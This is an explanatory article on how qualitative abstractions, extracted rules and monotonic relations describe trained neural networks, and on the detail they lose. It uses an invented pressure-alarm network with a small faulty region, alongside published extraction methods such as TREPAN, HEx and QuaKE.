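# Qualitative descriptions of neural network behaviour and the detail they lose

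## What is a qualitative description of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. During training, an algorithm gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs are close to the desired outputs on a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the function takes in numbers, such as sensor readings, and returns a number or a category. A qualitative description is a much shorter account of this function in terms a person can keep in mind, such as "alarm if pressure is low" or "risk rises with age". Engineers write such descriptions to check a network before relying on it, to explain its outputs, or to look for places where it goes wrong. Every such description leaves out detail, and its value depends on which details it omits.

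Anyone who has a network's weights can write down its exact form, but would learn almost nothing from it. In 2025 Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza, in *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis*, trained a network to detect faults in the compressed-air unit of a metro train. It is small by present standards, with two layers of 64 neurons and one output neuron. Each of the 128 neurons multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output neuron computes a similar sum and maps it to a number between 0 and 1. With only two inputs, a network of this layout has 4,417 weights and constants. Someone who printed them all would have a complete description of the network and still not know when it reports a fault. Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, made the same complaint about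 physics, that the exact value of every variable at every instant describes a machine completely but gives little insight into how it works.

### An alarm network and its summary

An alarm network might take two inputs, a pressure between 0 and 10 and a temperature between 0 and 100. It should sound the alarm whenever the pressure is below 7, and it does, except when the pressure is between 6.0 and 6.2 and the temperature is above 95. This faulty region has an area of 0.2 × 5 = 1, out of 10 × 100 = 1,000 for all possible readings. An engineer who tried the network at a few hundred random settings would probably miss the region and write down "alarm if pressure is LOW".

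The example is invented, but its pocket has a realistic shape. Deé-Lukács and colleagues examined the samples that the metro network got wrong and a simpler model got right. One rule describing these samples defines a small box: discharge-valve pressure from −0.01 to 1.684, oil temperature from 66.6 to 70.225, and pneumatic-panel pressure below 6.86.

In the engineer's summary, LOW is a *qualitative value*, a named category that stands for an interval of numbers. A *landmark* is a number at which one qualitative value ends and the next begins. The summary needs only one landmark, at pressure 7, which separates LOW (from 0 up to but not including 7) from HIGH (from 7 to 10). The two intervals form an *interval partition* because they do not overlap and together cover the whole scale, so every reading has exactly one qualitative value. Readings of 2.0 and 6.1 are both LOW, so the summary loses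 the difference between them. *Qualitative abstraction* is the general name for replacing numerical values and relations with a few categories or with directions of change.

Landmarks often come from the thresholds in a rule. One rule from the metro data has the condition "reservoir reading is at most 7.98", so 7.98 becomes a landmark and the reading is described as LOW or HIGH. People who know the machine choose these names.

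A well-formed partition can still be useless. In *Qualitative Process Theory*, Forbus (1984) asked that the distinctions a description makes be relevant to the reasoning at hand, and gave the example of a pan of water on a stove. If the estimate of the water's temperature changes from "70 to 80 degrees Fahrenheit" to "70 to 85", the account stays the same, since the water is simply heating up. If the estimate changes to "70 to 220", the water may be boiling. The boiling point is therefore a useful landmark and 85 is not. In the alarm network, a landmark at temperature 50 would be equally useless. A landmark at 95 matters, but only within a narrow band of pressures, and an engineer who has not found the pocket has no reason to put one there.

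Other descriptions use directions instead of categories. A *monotonic relation* holds when the output never falls (or never rises) as one input rises and the others stay fixed. *Learning Qualitative Models from Numerical Data*, by Žabkar, Možina and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, in which the partial derivative of the output with respect to the input keeps one sign throughout a region. Its example is the period of a pendulum, T = 2π√(l/g). The qualitative version keeps only that T rises with the length l and falls with the gravitational acceleration g. An alarm that is either on (1) or off (0) needs the looser first definition, because its output is flat except where it jumps.

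For the alarm network, the statement "the output never rises as pressure rises" is true at every temperature up to 95 degrees but false at 97, where the alarm is on at pressure 5.9, off at 6.1 and on again at 6.3. "The output never rises as temperature rises" is true without exception, but it would also be true of a network that ignored temperature. Forbus stressed how little such a relation conveys. The statement that the water level in a cup increases with the amount of water is compatible with a level equal to the amount, to its square, or to the amount times the temperature.

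A *surrogate model* is a simple model used to describe a more complex one. A common choice is a small decision tree, a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs with an answer at the end of each path. Each question contains a threshold, so a tree translates directly into landmarks and qualitative values.

### Physics without exact numbers

This vocabulary is older than the networks people now use it to describe. It comes from qualitative reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence whose researchers wanted programs to draw sensible conclusions about boilers, springs and valves from incomplete information. The handbook chapter *Qualitative Reasoning* traces the field to Johan de Kleer's 1977 work on textbook mechanics problems. Žabkar and colleagues trace its foundations to papers that de Kleer and Brown, Forbus, and Benjamin Kuipers published between 1984 and 1986.

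De Kleer and Brown reduced most variables to the three values +, 0 and −. They described a valve with the equation ∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0, where the terms are the directions of change of the pressure across the valve, the open area and the flow. If the area grows and the flow stays constant, one can conclude without any numbers that the pressure must fall. Forbus compared quantities with one another, such as the water levels in two adjacent tanks, because processes such as flow start and stop when these orderings change. Kuipers (1986), in *Qualitative Simulation*, described each quantity by its position among an ordered set of landmarks and its direction of change, for example a water temperature "between 32 and 212 °F, and rising".

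Kuipers also let a simulation add new landmarks as it ran, because +, 0 and − alone can't distinguish some behaviours. For example, a spring that loses a little energy at every swing and one that swings for ever have the same description, an endless alternation of signs. That description is correct for both springs, but it leaves out the size of the swings, which is how they differ.

All of these researchers started from a model of the machine, such as equations or a list of components with known laws, and removed detail from it. A trained network comes with no comparable list of parts and laws, so descriptions of it usually start from a sample of its outputs.

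### Fidelity, accuracy and ease of understanding

The description "Alarm if pressure is LOW" matches the correct behaviour at every possible reading, so its *accuracy*, or agreement with the true answer, is perfect. Its *fidelity*, or measured agreement with the network (usually the share of inputs on which the two match), is slightly lower because the description omits a mistake the network makes. If the engineers add "except at pressures from 6.0 to 6.2 when the temperature is above 95", the description includes that mistake, so fidelity becomes perfect and accuracy drops. The longer version is better for anyone who wants to know what the installed alarm will do. Researchers also use the term *faithfulness* for the general property of representing the network correctly, of which fidelity is one measure.

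*Comprehensibility* is how well a person can use a description to predict, check or correct the network, and it is separate from fidelity. The printout of 4,417 constants has perfect fidelity, but nobody can use it for these purposes. "Alarm if temperature is HIGH" is as easy to read as the engineer's summary but is wrong about most of the chart. The short sentence that includes the exception does well on both fidelity and comprehensibility, but only because this network has a single pocket with straight edges.

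The rate at which a description agrees with a network does not show how often either is correct, or which is correct when they differ. Deé-Lukács and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the same fault records as their metro network and compared both with the recorded truth on 303,390 test samples. The tree and the network gave the same answer on 299,516 samples (98.7%), but on 1,279 of these both reported a fault where there was none. Only the tree was right on 137 samples, including 90 real faults that the network missed, and only the network was right on 3,737.

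### In which direction a description errs

A description can be wrong because it rules out something the network does or because it allows something the network never does. The first error is far worse for a safety check. A *sound abstraction* is a description that avoids this error by allowing everything the network can do, though it may also allow things the network cannot do.

The classic case is QSIM, the simulation method that Kuipers published in 1986. It takes a qualitative state and works out which states could come next. Kuipers's simplest example is a ball on its way up. The height is rising, the velocity is positive and falling, and the acceleration is constant and negative. QSIM first lists every next step that a smoothly changing quantity could take. The height can keep rising or come to a stop. The velocity has four options:

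- stay positive and keep falling
- reach zero while still falling
- reach zero and level off there
- level off at some positive value

QSIM then deletes whatever contradicts the constraints. Because the acceleration is negative, the velocity cannot level off, which removes two of the options. The height can keep rising only while the velocity is positive and can stop only when the velocity is zero, which leaves two combinations. One is the ball's current state, so the only successor is the state in which the ball reaches its highest point.

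QSIM begins with every possible step and deletes only contradictions, so it never discards a real behaviour. Kuipers proved that every sufficiently smooth solution of a differential equation that fits the qualitative model matches some behaviour in QSIM's output. But QSIM can also output behaviours that match no solution. For a block on a spring that slides without friction, it produces three continuations after the first full swing, with the next swing equal, smaller or larger. Only the equal swing is physically possible, because the energy of the system is constant. The qualitative state carries too little information to rule out the other two, but adding conservation of energy as an explicit constraint removes them.

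Such repairs have a limit. *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation* (Yılmaz and Say, 2006) reports a 2003 proof by Say and Akın that no program with QSIM's vocabulary and coverage guarantee can avoid spurious behaviours on every model. A simulator with a poorer vocabulary might fall outside the proof, but its output would be less informative. Yılmaz and Say remark that a simulator unable to tell negative numbers from other numbers might well produce nothing spurious, but only because its output would amount to "everything is possible".

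If a sound description predicts no catastrophic failure, Yılmaz and Say point out, that proves the modelled system will not have one. If it does predict a failure, the failure may be real or spurious, and someone has to investigate. Shults and Kuipers (1997) used this guarantee to build a method for proving statements about every solution of a system at once. Kuipers (2001) explains in the encyclopedia article *Qualitative Simulation* that the method can establish that something always happens, but not that something can happen. The proof also applies only to the model, so it guarantees nothing about a machine that the constraints describe wrongly.

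If LOW and HIGH are the only categories, a sound description of the alarm network would be "if pressure is HIGH, silence; if pressure is LOW, alarm or silence". This is vague, and it casts doubt on the network's behaviour at a pressure of 2.0, where nothing is wrong, but it does not hide the pocket of LOW pressures where the network stays silent. "Alarm if pressure is LOW" is unsound because it hides that pocket.

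A surrogate fitted to samples has no such guarantee and can err in either direction. Suppose a tree-fitting program places its threshold midway between the nearest samples on either side of the true landmark. If those samples lie at pressures 6.90 and 7.02, the threshold is 6.96, and the tree gives no alarm between 6.96 and 7, where the network does. If they lie at 6.97 and 7.05, the threshold is 7.01, and the tree gives an alarm between 7 and 7.01, where the network does not. If no sample falls in the pocket, the program has no basis for including temperature in the tree.

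Deé-Lukács and colleagues tried to make their tree err by raising false alarms rather than by missing faults. They gave faulty samples ten times the weight of normal ones, then refitted the tree ten times, each time multiplying the weight of every missed fault by 1.5. On the test data, the final tree missed one real fault and raised 5,015 false alarms, while the network missed 90 faults and raised 1,326 false alarms. The tree still differed from the network in both directions, reporting a fault on 3,826 samples where the network did not and reporting none on 48 where the network did. The researchers liken surrogate modelling to abstract interpretation, a formal method that maps the states of a program to coarser ones. Both methods discard detail, but surrogate modelling lacks the guarantee that abstract interpretation gets by working from the program itself. Comparable methods for networks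 work from the weights, whereas the metro tree is based on samples, and its results on them do not bound what the network does between them.

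## How is a network turned into categories and rules?

An engineer can derive rules from a network without looking at its weights. They run it on many inputs, record its outputs, fit a small decision tree or a list of rules to the records, and use the thresholds as landmarks. Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues (2022), in *Hypercube-Based Methods for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, call such methods *pedagogical*. *Decompositional* methods work from the network's internal structure instead. Pedagogical methods work with any kind of model, but they use only the network's responses to the inputs tried.

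### From samples to landmarks

Suppose the engineer tries the alarm network on 10,000 combinations of pressure and temperature, spread evenly over the chart. The network sounds the alarm on 6,990 of them. It stays silent on 3,000 readings with a pressure of 7 or more and on 10 readings in the faulty region.

A typical tree-fitting program tries every threshold on both inputs and keeps the one that best separates alarms from silences, which here is pressure 7. All 3,000 samples on the high side are silent, so that branch needs no further questions. The low side has 6,990 alarms and 10 silences, so the program searches again within it. It uses the Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group is, to pick temperature 95, then pressure 6.0, then pressure 6.2. Every path now ends in a *leaf* whose samples all have the same output.

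To turn a tree into rules, Deé-Lukács and colleagues join the conditions along each path with "and", then join the paths that end in a positive answer with "or". For this tree, the alarm sounds if

- pressure is below 7 and temperature is at most 95, or
- pressure is below 6.0 and temperature is above 95, or
- pressure is from 6.2 up to 7 and temperature is above 95.

The pressure ranges in these rules overlap, so they do not yet form an interval partition. The engineer cuts the pressure scale at each threshold (6.0, 6.2 and 7), which gives four intervals. Temperature has two intervals, divided at 95. The engineer can merge two neighbouring intervals if both give the same output for every value of the other input, but no pair here meets that condition.

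The last step is to name the intervals. LOW and HIGH are obvious names for the two ends of the pressure scale. The band from 6.0 to 6.2 is harder to name because it doesn't correspond to anything in the machine.

### What a depth limit removes

Engineers usually limit a tree's depth, the number of questions on its longest path, to keep it readable. A leaf may then contain samples with different outputs, and the program gives that leaf the majority output. The table shows what happens to the leaf that contains the faulty region.

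| Depth limit | Readings in the leaf | Alarms | Silences | Leaf's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressure below 7 | 6,990 | 10 | alarm |
| 2 | pressure below 7, temperature above 95 | 340 | 10 | alarm |
| 3 | pressure 6.0 to 7, temperature above 95 | 40 | 10 | alarm |
| 4 | pressure 6.0 to 6.2, temperature above 95 | 0 | 10 | silence |

At depths 2 and 3 the tree splits on temperature, but both branches lead to an alarm. Once the engineer merges intervals with the same output, the temperature landmark disappears and only "alarm if pressure is LOW" remains. Fidelity is 99.9% at depths 1 to 3 and 100% at depth 4, so an engineer who raised the depth limit one step at a time until fidelity stopped improving would stop at depth 1.

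A tree of depth 3 could describe this network exactly if it split on temperature first. The program does not find that tree because it chooses each split by how much that split immediately helps, and a first split at 95 degrees hardly separates the cases with an alarm from those without one.

The sample matters as much as the depth limit. If the engineer drew 1,000 readings at random, there would be a 37% chance that none fell in the faulty region. In that case, the tree would be pure after one question, and raising the limit would change nothing.

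### Fresh inputs from the network

Each question in a tree is chosen using fewer samples than the one before. In the alarm example, the program chose the fourth question using only 50 samples. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes a program called TREPAN that gets around this shortage. Because a trained network can label any input, TREPAN generates new inputs wherever the tree needs them and has the network label them.

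At each branch, TREPAN generates random examples that satisfy the conditions on the path so far. It draws the value of each input separately from a distribution estimated from the training data, so it can test combinations that never occurred in the records, though some may be impossible in practice. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. For the fourth question in the alarm tree, about 200 of those 1,000 would lie in the faulty region if the readings were spread evenly.

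TREPAN also decides which branch to extend next. For each branch *n* it computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs on which that branch is wrong. For the LOW branch of the alarm tree it is 0.7 × 1/700 = 0.001, so in a larger tree with commoner errors elsewhere this branch would wait at the back of the queue.

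The stopping rule is a bigger obstacle. With the published settings, TREPAN turns a branch into a leaf once there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there have the same output. In the LOW branch the figure is 99.86%, so TREPAN would stop after one question and return "alarm if pressure is below 7". It could query the network in the faulty region any number of times, but the search would end before anything prompted it to do so.

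A question in a TREPAN tree can be an *m-of-n* test, which succeeds if at least *m* of *n* listed conditions hold. Such tests shorten the tree but make each question longer. Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four data sets, with at most 15 questions per tree, and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that fits trees to the training data. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 neurons.

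| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree (C4.5 / TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

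These results are thirty years old and the networks were tiny, but the trees still disagreed with the networks on 4% to 14% of test cases. In the alarm example, a disagreement rate of that size would be at least forty times the area of the faulty region.

### Choosing all the rules at once

The alarm tree missed its shortest exact form because the program picked questions one at a time. *Boolean Rules via Column Generation*, a method by Dash, Günlük and Wei, instead treats the choice of a whole rule set as a single optimisation problem. Each candidate rule is a set of conditions joined by "and", and the description gives the alarm if at least one chosen rule applies. As Deé-Lukács and colleagues set it out, the method minimises

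Σ ξᵢ (over alarm samples) + Σ Σ wₖ (over silent samples i and the rules k that cover them).

Here ξᵢ is 1 if no chosen rule covers alarm sample *i*, and wₖ is 1 if rule *k* is in the chosen set. The first sum counts missed alarms. The second counts false alarms, but it counts a silent sample twice if two chosen rules cover it. A separate constraint caps the total complexity of the chosen rules at C.

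The large number of possible rules makes the problem difficult. With 100 possible thresholds on each of two scales, there are 5,151 possible intervals per scale and about 26.5 million rules that pair an interval on one scale with an interval on the other. The program therefore starts with a few simple rules and solves an easier version of the problem, in which wₖ can be a fraction, meaning that a rule can be partly chosen. A second calculation, called the pricing problem, finds the missing rule that would reduce the total most. The program adds this rule and solves again, repeating the process until no missing rule would help. This gives the best solution to the easier version, but the program must still decide whether to include or leave out each rule.

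For the 10,000 alarm samples, the single rule "pressure below 7" gives the same output as the network on all but the 10 readings in the faulty region. Three rules together match the network on every sample: "pressure below 6.0", "pressure at least 6.2 and below 7", and "pressure below 7 and temperature at most 95". They contain five conditions in all. If C limits a description to four conditions or fewer, the single rule is the best available, and the optimiser correctly returns it even though it omits the faulty region.

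### Dividing the inputs into boxes

Hypercube methods divide the range of inputs into boxes and give each box an output. With two inputs a box is a rectangle, and with more it is a *hypercube*. Sabbatini and colleagues describe a common procedure that approximates the model within each box and writes a rule for each in the form "if the input is in this box, the output is this". For a classifier, the approximation is usually the most common output in the box. The aim is to match the model closely while using few boxes, but these goals conflict.

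The methods differ in how they place the boxes. Iter starts with small boxes and expands them towards the neighbouring region with the most similar output, but may stop before they cover the whole space. GridEx starts with the whole space and splits it repeatedly. It discards any box that contains no training samples, on the assumption that no rule is needed there. If the alarm network's training records contained no temperature above 95, GridEx could discard the box that contains the fault.

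*Hierarchical Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2025) presents HEx, a method that always covers the whole space. HEx splits a box only if the box's error exceeds a user-chosen threshold and the depth limit allows another split. It keeps a smaller box only if that box's most common output differs from that of the nearest larger box HEx has kept. After each split, it merges neighbouring boxes if the error of the combined box stays within the threshold.

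Suppose the threshold is 8%. The faulty region fills a tenth of the box with pressures from 6 to 7 and temperatures from 90 to 100, so the box's error is 10% and HEx would split it further. But HEx might first merge this box with its clean neighbour, which covers pressures from 5 to 6 at the same temperatures. The merged box's error would be 5%, so HEx would not split it and the fault would stay hidden.

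Boxes in HEx can lie inside other boxes, and the innermost one takes priority, so a short ordered list can describe the alarm network: silence if pressure is from 6.0 to 6.2 and temperature is above 95; otherwise alarm if pressure is below 7; otherwise silence. Without the order, the rules would give both silence and an alarm at pressure 6.1 and temperature 97. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules *consistent* if some network could satisfy all of them, and *exhaustive* if they allow at most one output for every input. The rules "alarm if pressure is below 7, otherwise silence" pass both tests but misdescribe this network, because neither test compares the rules with the network.

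### A description or a rival

All these methods can fit rules to the network's outputs or to the true labels in the original data. The rules describe the network if they are fitted to its outputs. Fitting them to the true labels, possibly with the same program, produces a separate model of the same task, which may agree with the network only because both are usually right.

In the faulty region the true label is "alarm", so a tree fitted to the true labels would never reproduce the fault, even with millions of samples and no depth limit. The metro tree from the previous section is a competing model fitted to true labels.

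The program CReEPy, described by Sabbatini and Calegari (2024) in *Untying Black Boxes with Clustering-Based Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, replaces the true labels with a model's predictions when explaining the model, and keeps the true labels when learning rules from the data. Sabbatini and Calegari also scored several methods against both the true labels and a model's predictions on a small set of iris measurements. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, not a neural network. Three rules from GridEx scored 0.97 against the true species and 0.94 against the model, while a decision tree scored 0.94 and 0.97. GridEx therefore looks better for identifying flowers, and the tree for learning what the classifier does, but the data set is so small that a few flowers account for the gap.

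Rules can also be more accurate when they are learned from a network's outputs instead of the original labels. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets. *NeuroRule* (2026) reports that, on three clinical data sets, rules evolved from a network's outputs were usually more accurate than rules evolved from the data. A likely reason is that the network has already smoothed out some of the noise in the labels.

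The *NeuroRule* rules were more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. That is useful to anyone who wants to replace the network with the rules, but it is a flaw in the rules as a description of the network, because they can be more accurate only where they disagree with it.

### Rules from recent networks

Recent extraction methods still work mostly with small networks. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) derives logic rules from networks with 32 to 128 hidden neurons. Its largest network was 96.3% accurate, and the rules extracted from it were 94% accurate. Such closeness is weak evidence of high fidelity, although the paper treats it as a sign of it. The network and the rules could disagree on anywhere from 2.3% of cases, if their errors overlap as much as possible, to 9.7%, if they make errors on different inputs.

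*Bern2Edge* (2026) measures fidelity directly and reports 91.8% on telescope data, in a comparison based on a network with ten inputs and hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons. Its extraction uses a purity threshold of 0.85. Purity normally means the share of a group that belongs to its most common class, so a fault as small as the alarm network's would go unnoticed.

The fidelity of a set of rules can depend more on the conditions the rules are built from than on how many rules there are. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from networks that classify points in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On the citation data set Cora, its method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an earlier method reached 78.6% with 318.

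### Exact equivalents

Some decompositional methods produce a description that matches the network on every input. They rely on how a ReLU, the type of neuron in the metro network's two layers, replaces a negative sum with zero. For any given set of neurons that output zero, the rest of the network reduces to a linear formula. A tree can therefore reproduce the network exactly. Each branching point tests whether one neuron's sum is positive, and each leaf holds the formula for that combination of results.

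*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) proves that several types of neural network can be converted into equivalent decision trees, and provides an algorithm, RENTT, that builds them. A tree matches its network exactly only if the neurons' functions consist of straight pieces. Curved functions have to be approximated with many straight pieces, which can make the tree too large to build. RENTT is faster and uses less memory than an earlier program, but the researchers warn that it may still be unable to handle image tasks.

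For an alarm network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, such a tree could have up to 4.3 million leaves. Each neuron in the first layer corresponds to a straight line across the chart of pressure and temperature, and 64 lines can cut the chart into at most 2,081 pieces. The second layer can cut each of those into at most 2,081 smaller pieces. A trained network would probably need far fewer leaves. But an exact conversion would not necessarily produce the five-leaf tree of depth 4 that describes this alarm, because the conversion reproduces every bend in the network's function, including those that never affect the alarm.

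The questions are also hard to turn into landmarks. A neuron might test whether pressure + 0.1 × temperature is above 15. The answer changes at 90 degrees when the pressure is 6 and at 70 degrees when it is 8, so no single landmark on either scale can replace the question. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand. They use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. These contributions are easier to read but again leave out detail.

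Other claims of equivalence are looser. In *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) run a network on a chosen set of inputs and trace which connections contributed to each output. They ignore contributions below an adjustable cut-off and combine the remaining paths into a tree. The tree therefore depends on the chosen inputs and leaves out small effects, and they note that a setting that makes the paths clearer also lowers accuracy. They built a working prototype but left measuring its fidelity to future work, so "equivalent" in the title describes an aim.

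Other work uses formulas in Łukasiewicz logic instead of trees. In this logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. If A has the value *a* and B has the value *b*, then "A and B" has the value *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative. A ReLU neuron performs the same calculation, so a formula can match a neuron exactly. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) starts from a ReLU network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. It first replaces each neuron with an equivalent that suits the logic, without changing the network's output on any input. The argument applies to networks of any size, but the resulting formula may be long.

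*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses networks designed for this logic. If every neuron meets a certain condition, the extracted formula matches the network exactly. Otherwise, the formula approximates the network, with a measurable bound on the error. RENTT converts an ordinary ReLU network into an exactly equivalent tree, though the tree may be too large to read. The Łukasiewicz paper's claim that extracting rules after ordinary training always loses some fidelity is therefore true of a small tree fitted to samples, but not of RENTT.

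## How is a network turned into monotonic relations?

An engineer can use a set of rules to look up a network's output for a given reading, and a monotonic relation to work out which way the output moves when one input changes. For example, a doctor who knows that a network's risk score rises with age can tell which of two otherwise identical patients will score higher, without knowing either score.

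Monotonic relations are based on the *partial derivative*, the rate at which an output changes as one input rises and the others stay fixed. The qualitative version keeps only the derivative's sign (+, − or 0), so 3.7 becomes + and −0.02 becomes −. For the function f(x, y) = x² − y², the partial derivative with respect to x is 2x, so f rises with x where x is positive and falls with x where x is negative, whatever the value of y.

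These signs are easy to get from a network. Training software already calculates how the output responds to each weight, and the same calculation extends to the inputs. An engineer can also raise one input slightly and see whether the output rises or falls. But each sign holds only at the point where the engineer measured it, while a useful description has to cover a whole region of inputs.

### A different relation in each region

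Dorian Šuc and Ivan Bratko's program QUIN divides the inputs into regions with a *qualitative tree*. Its questions are the same kind as a decision tree's, but each leaf holds a monotonic relation instead of an output. Žabkar, Vladušič and colleagues demonstrate QUIN on y = x² in *Using Qualitative Constraints In Ozone Prediction*. They gave it 20 random points between −2 and 2, and it returned a tree with one question, whether x is at most −0.01. If so, y decreases as x increases; otherwise, y increases with x. The threshold differs slightly from the correct value of 0 because QUIN inferred it from the sample alone.

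They then ran QUIN on half-hourly weather and air measurements from Nova Gorica, a small Slovenian city with high ozone levels. The tree splits the day at 5 a.m. and 5.30 p.m. In most leaves for the hours between, ozone rises as the day goes on. One of these leaves also has ozone rising with humidity, which the researchers found "not very logical". When they checked, the slope was almost zero, but the tree uses the same plus sign for steep and negligible slopes.

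A relation with several inputs also may not determine whether the output rises or falls. If ozone rises with sunlight and falls with nitrogen dioxide, it could rise or fall when both increase. QUIN is therefore biased toward relations with few inputs. It is slow because it compares every pair of samples, and 10,000 samples make about 50 million pairs. For Nova Gorica, the researchers kept every fourth measurement and gave QUIN four inputs at a time.

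The paper by Žabkar and colleagues with the pendulum example presents Padé, a method that avoids comparing all pairs. Padé estimates the partial derivative at each sample from nearby samples and replaces the sample's output with the sign of that derivative. An ordinary tree-fitting program then learns to predict the signs. The researchers tested Padé on formulas with known derivatives, using 1,000 random points for each. The table gives the results when Padé estimated the derivative by fitting a flat surface to each point's neighbours.

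| Function | Correct signs at the samples | Correct signs from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| x² − y², slope in x | 99% | over 99% |
| the same, with the heaviest noise | 80% | 92% |
| x³ − y, slope in y | 73–75% | 96–100% |
| sin x sin y | 81–88% | 51–52% |

In x³ − y, the slope in y is −1 everywhere, but the slope in x reaches 300 and obscures it, so about a quarter of its estimated signs are wrong. These errors are scattered at random, so the tree program treats them as noise and usually returns a single correct leaf, "falls with y". The signs for sin x sin y form a checkerboard of 56 cells. Any single cut leaves about as many pluses as minuses on each side, so the program finds no useful first split and the tree does little better than chance.

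Treating scattered signs as noise discards real behaviour when those signs are correct. Suppose an engineer takes 10,000 evenly spread readings of the alarm network and raises the pressure by 0.1 at each. The output changes at 110 of them. It goes from alarm to silence at 105 readings, 100 on crossing pressure 7 and 5 on entering the faulty region. It goes from silence back to alarm at the other 5, where the pressure leaves the faulty region. In their noise tests, Žabkar and colleagues required every leaf to hold at least a tenth of the samples. Under that limit, a tree fitted to these 110 signs could not put the 5 pluses in a separate leaf. It would predict that the output falls with pressure at all 110 readings, which is correct for about 95% of them.

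Both of these studies used measurements or formulas as their source, whereas Wotawa and Wotawa (2001) derived qualitative rules from a neural network that forecast ground-level ozone. They wanted knowledge that a forecaster could read and reuse where no physical model was available. A qualitative simulator could use some of the rules directly to generate future scenarios. A simulator given the constraint "the alarm output falls with pressure" would never generate a scenario in which rising pressure turns the alarm back on.

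### Ignoring small reversals

Real measurements wobble, so a curve that rises overall may contain hundreds of tiny falls. A strict definition would divide it into hundreds of monotonic pieces. Yan, Lemire and Brooks, in *Monotone Pieces Analysis for Qualitative Modeling* (2004), define monotonicity relative to a scale, δ. A series of measurements is *upward δ-monotone* if

- no later value is lower than an earlier one by δ or more, and
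- at least one later value is higher than an earlier one by δ or more.

The first condition covers all pairs of values, not only neighbours, because otherwise a series could fall a long way in steps slightly smaller than δ and still count as rising.

The ends of the δ-monotone pieces can serve as a first set of landmarks. If δ is zero, every change of direction begins a new piece. As δ grows, the number of pieces never increases, and once δ exceeds the full range of the data, no rising or falling trend remains. Yan and colleagues suggest setting δ well above the noise. If the noise level is unknown, an engineer can raise δ until there are no more pieces than expected. In one of their examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the chance that noise reverses the order of two values that truly differ by δ is below 1 in 2,000.

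The scale applies only to the height of a reversal, not its width. The alarm network's reversals at 97 degrees are changes between 0 and 1, so every δ up to 1 keeps them, even though the gap is only 0.2 wide. However, no choice of scale will reveal them if the engineer examines the pressure curve only at 50 and 90 degrees, where the output has no reversal.

Other methods apply a tolerance to probabilities. QuaKE is an algorithm that checks whether a variable X tends to rise with a variable Y, by computing

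C = ∏ max( P(X ≤ k | Y = a) − P(X ≤ k | Y = b) + ε, 0 ).

The product has one factor for each threshold k and each pair of Y values a < b. The difference is positive if small values of X are less likely at b than at a, as they should be if X rises with Y. A reversal makes the difference negative, which sets that factor, and therefore the whole product, to zero. The slack term ε prevents this for reversals smaller than ε.

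In *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Singh, Tenali and colleagues (2026) applied QuaKE to 162 recordings of word-naming tests. The speakers, who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment, had a minute to name words from a category, such as animals, or words that begin with a given letter. Neural networks transcribed the recordings and extracted the words, and simple programs computed eight features, such as average word length. QuaKE's relations came from a Bayesian network, a model of how probable each feature's values are given the values of others.

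Setting ε to 0 was less strict than it looks, because the researchers also split each feature into two values at its mean, and the diagnosis has only two values. That leaves one difference to test, and any difference other than exactly zero counts as monotonic. All 16 combinations of a feature and a task came out as monotonic. The directions of these relations are more informative. They matched all seven relations that the clinical experts had listed beforehand. They also showed that impaired speakers used shorter words in the category task but longer words in the letter task, though the experts were unsure about the second result. If it is real, pooling the two tasks could show little relation between impairment and word length, even though each task has one.

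In the alarm example, an engineer could test whether silence becomes more likely as pressure rises. With temperatures spread evenly, the chance of silence is 0% below pressure 6.0, 5% from 6.0 to 6.2, 0% from 6.2 to 7, and 100% above that. The fall from 5% to 0% is a reversal, but the relation would still pass with a slack of 0.1. If the engineer merged the middle two bands, the chances would rise from 0% to 1% to 100%, and the relation would pass with no slack.

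### Effects that cancel out

The 5% in that example is an average over all temperatures, and averages can hide far larger reversals. For example, a network might output x₁ × x₂, where x₂ is +1 in half of the records and −1 in the other half. The output rises by one for each unit increase in x₁ when x₂ is +1, and falls by one when x₂ is −1. The average effect of x₁ is therefore zero, although x₁ has a strong effect in every record.

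Analysts commonly use three kinds of plot to show how an output depends on one input.

A *partial dependence plot* shows the network's average output as one input varies. To find its height at x₁ = 3, the analyst sets x₁ to 3 in every record, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the network on all the records and averages the outputs.

*Individual curves* come from the same calculation without the last step, so each record has its own line.

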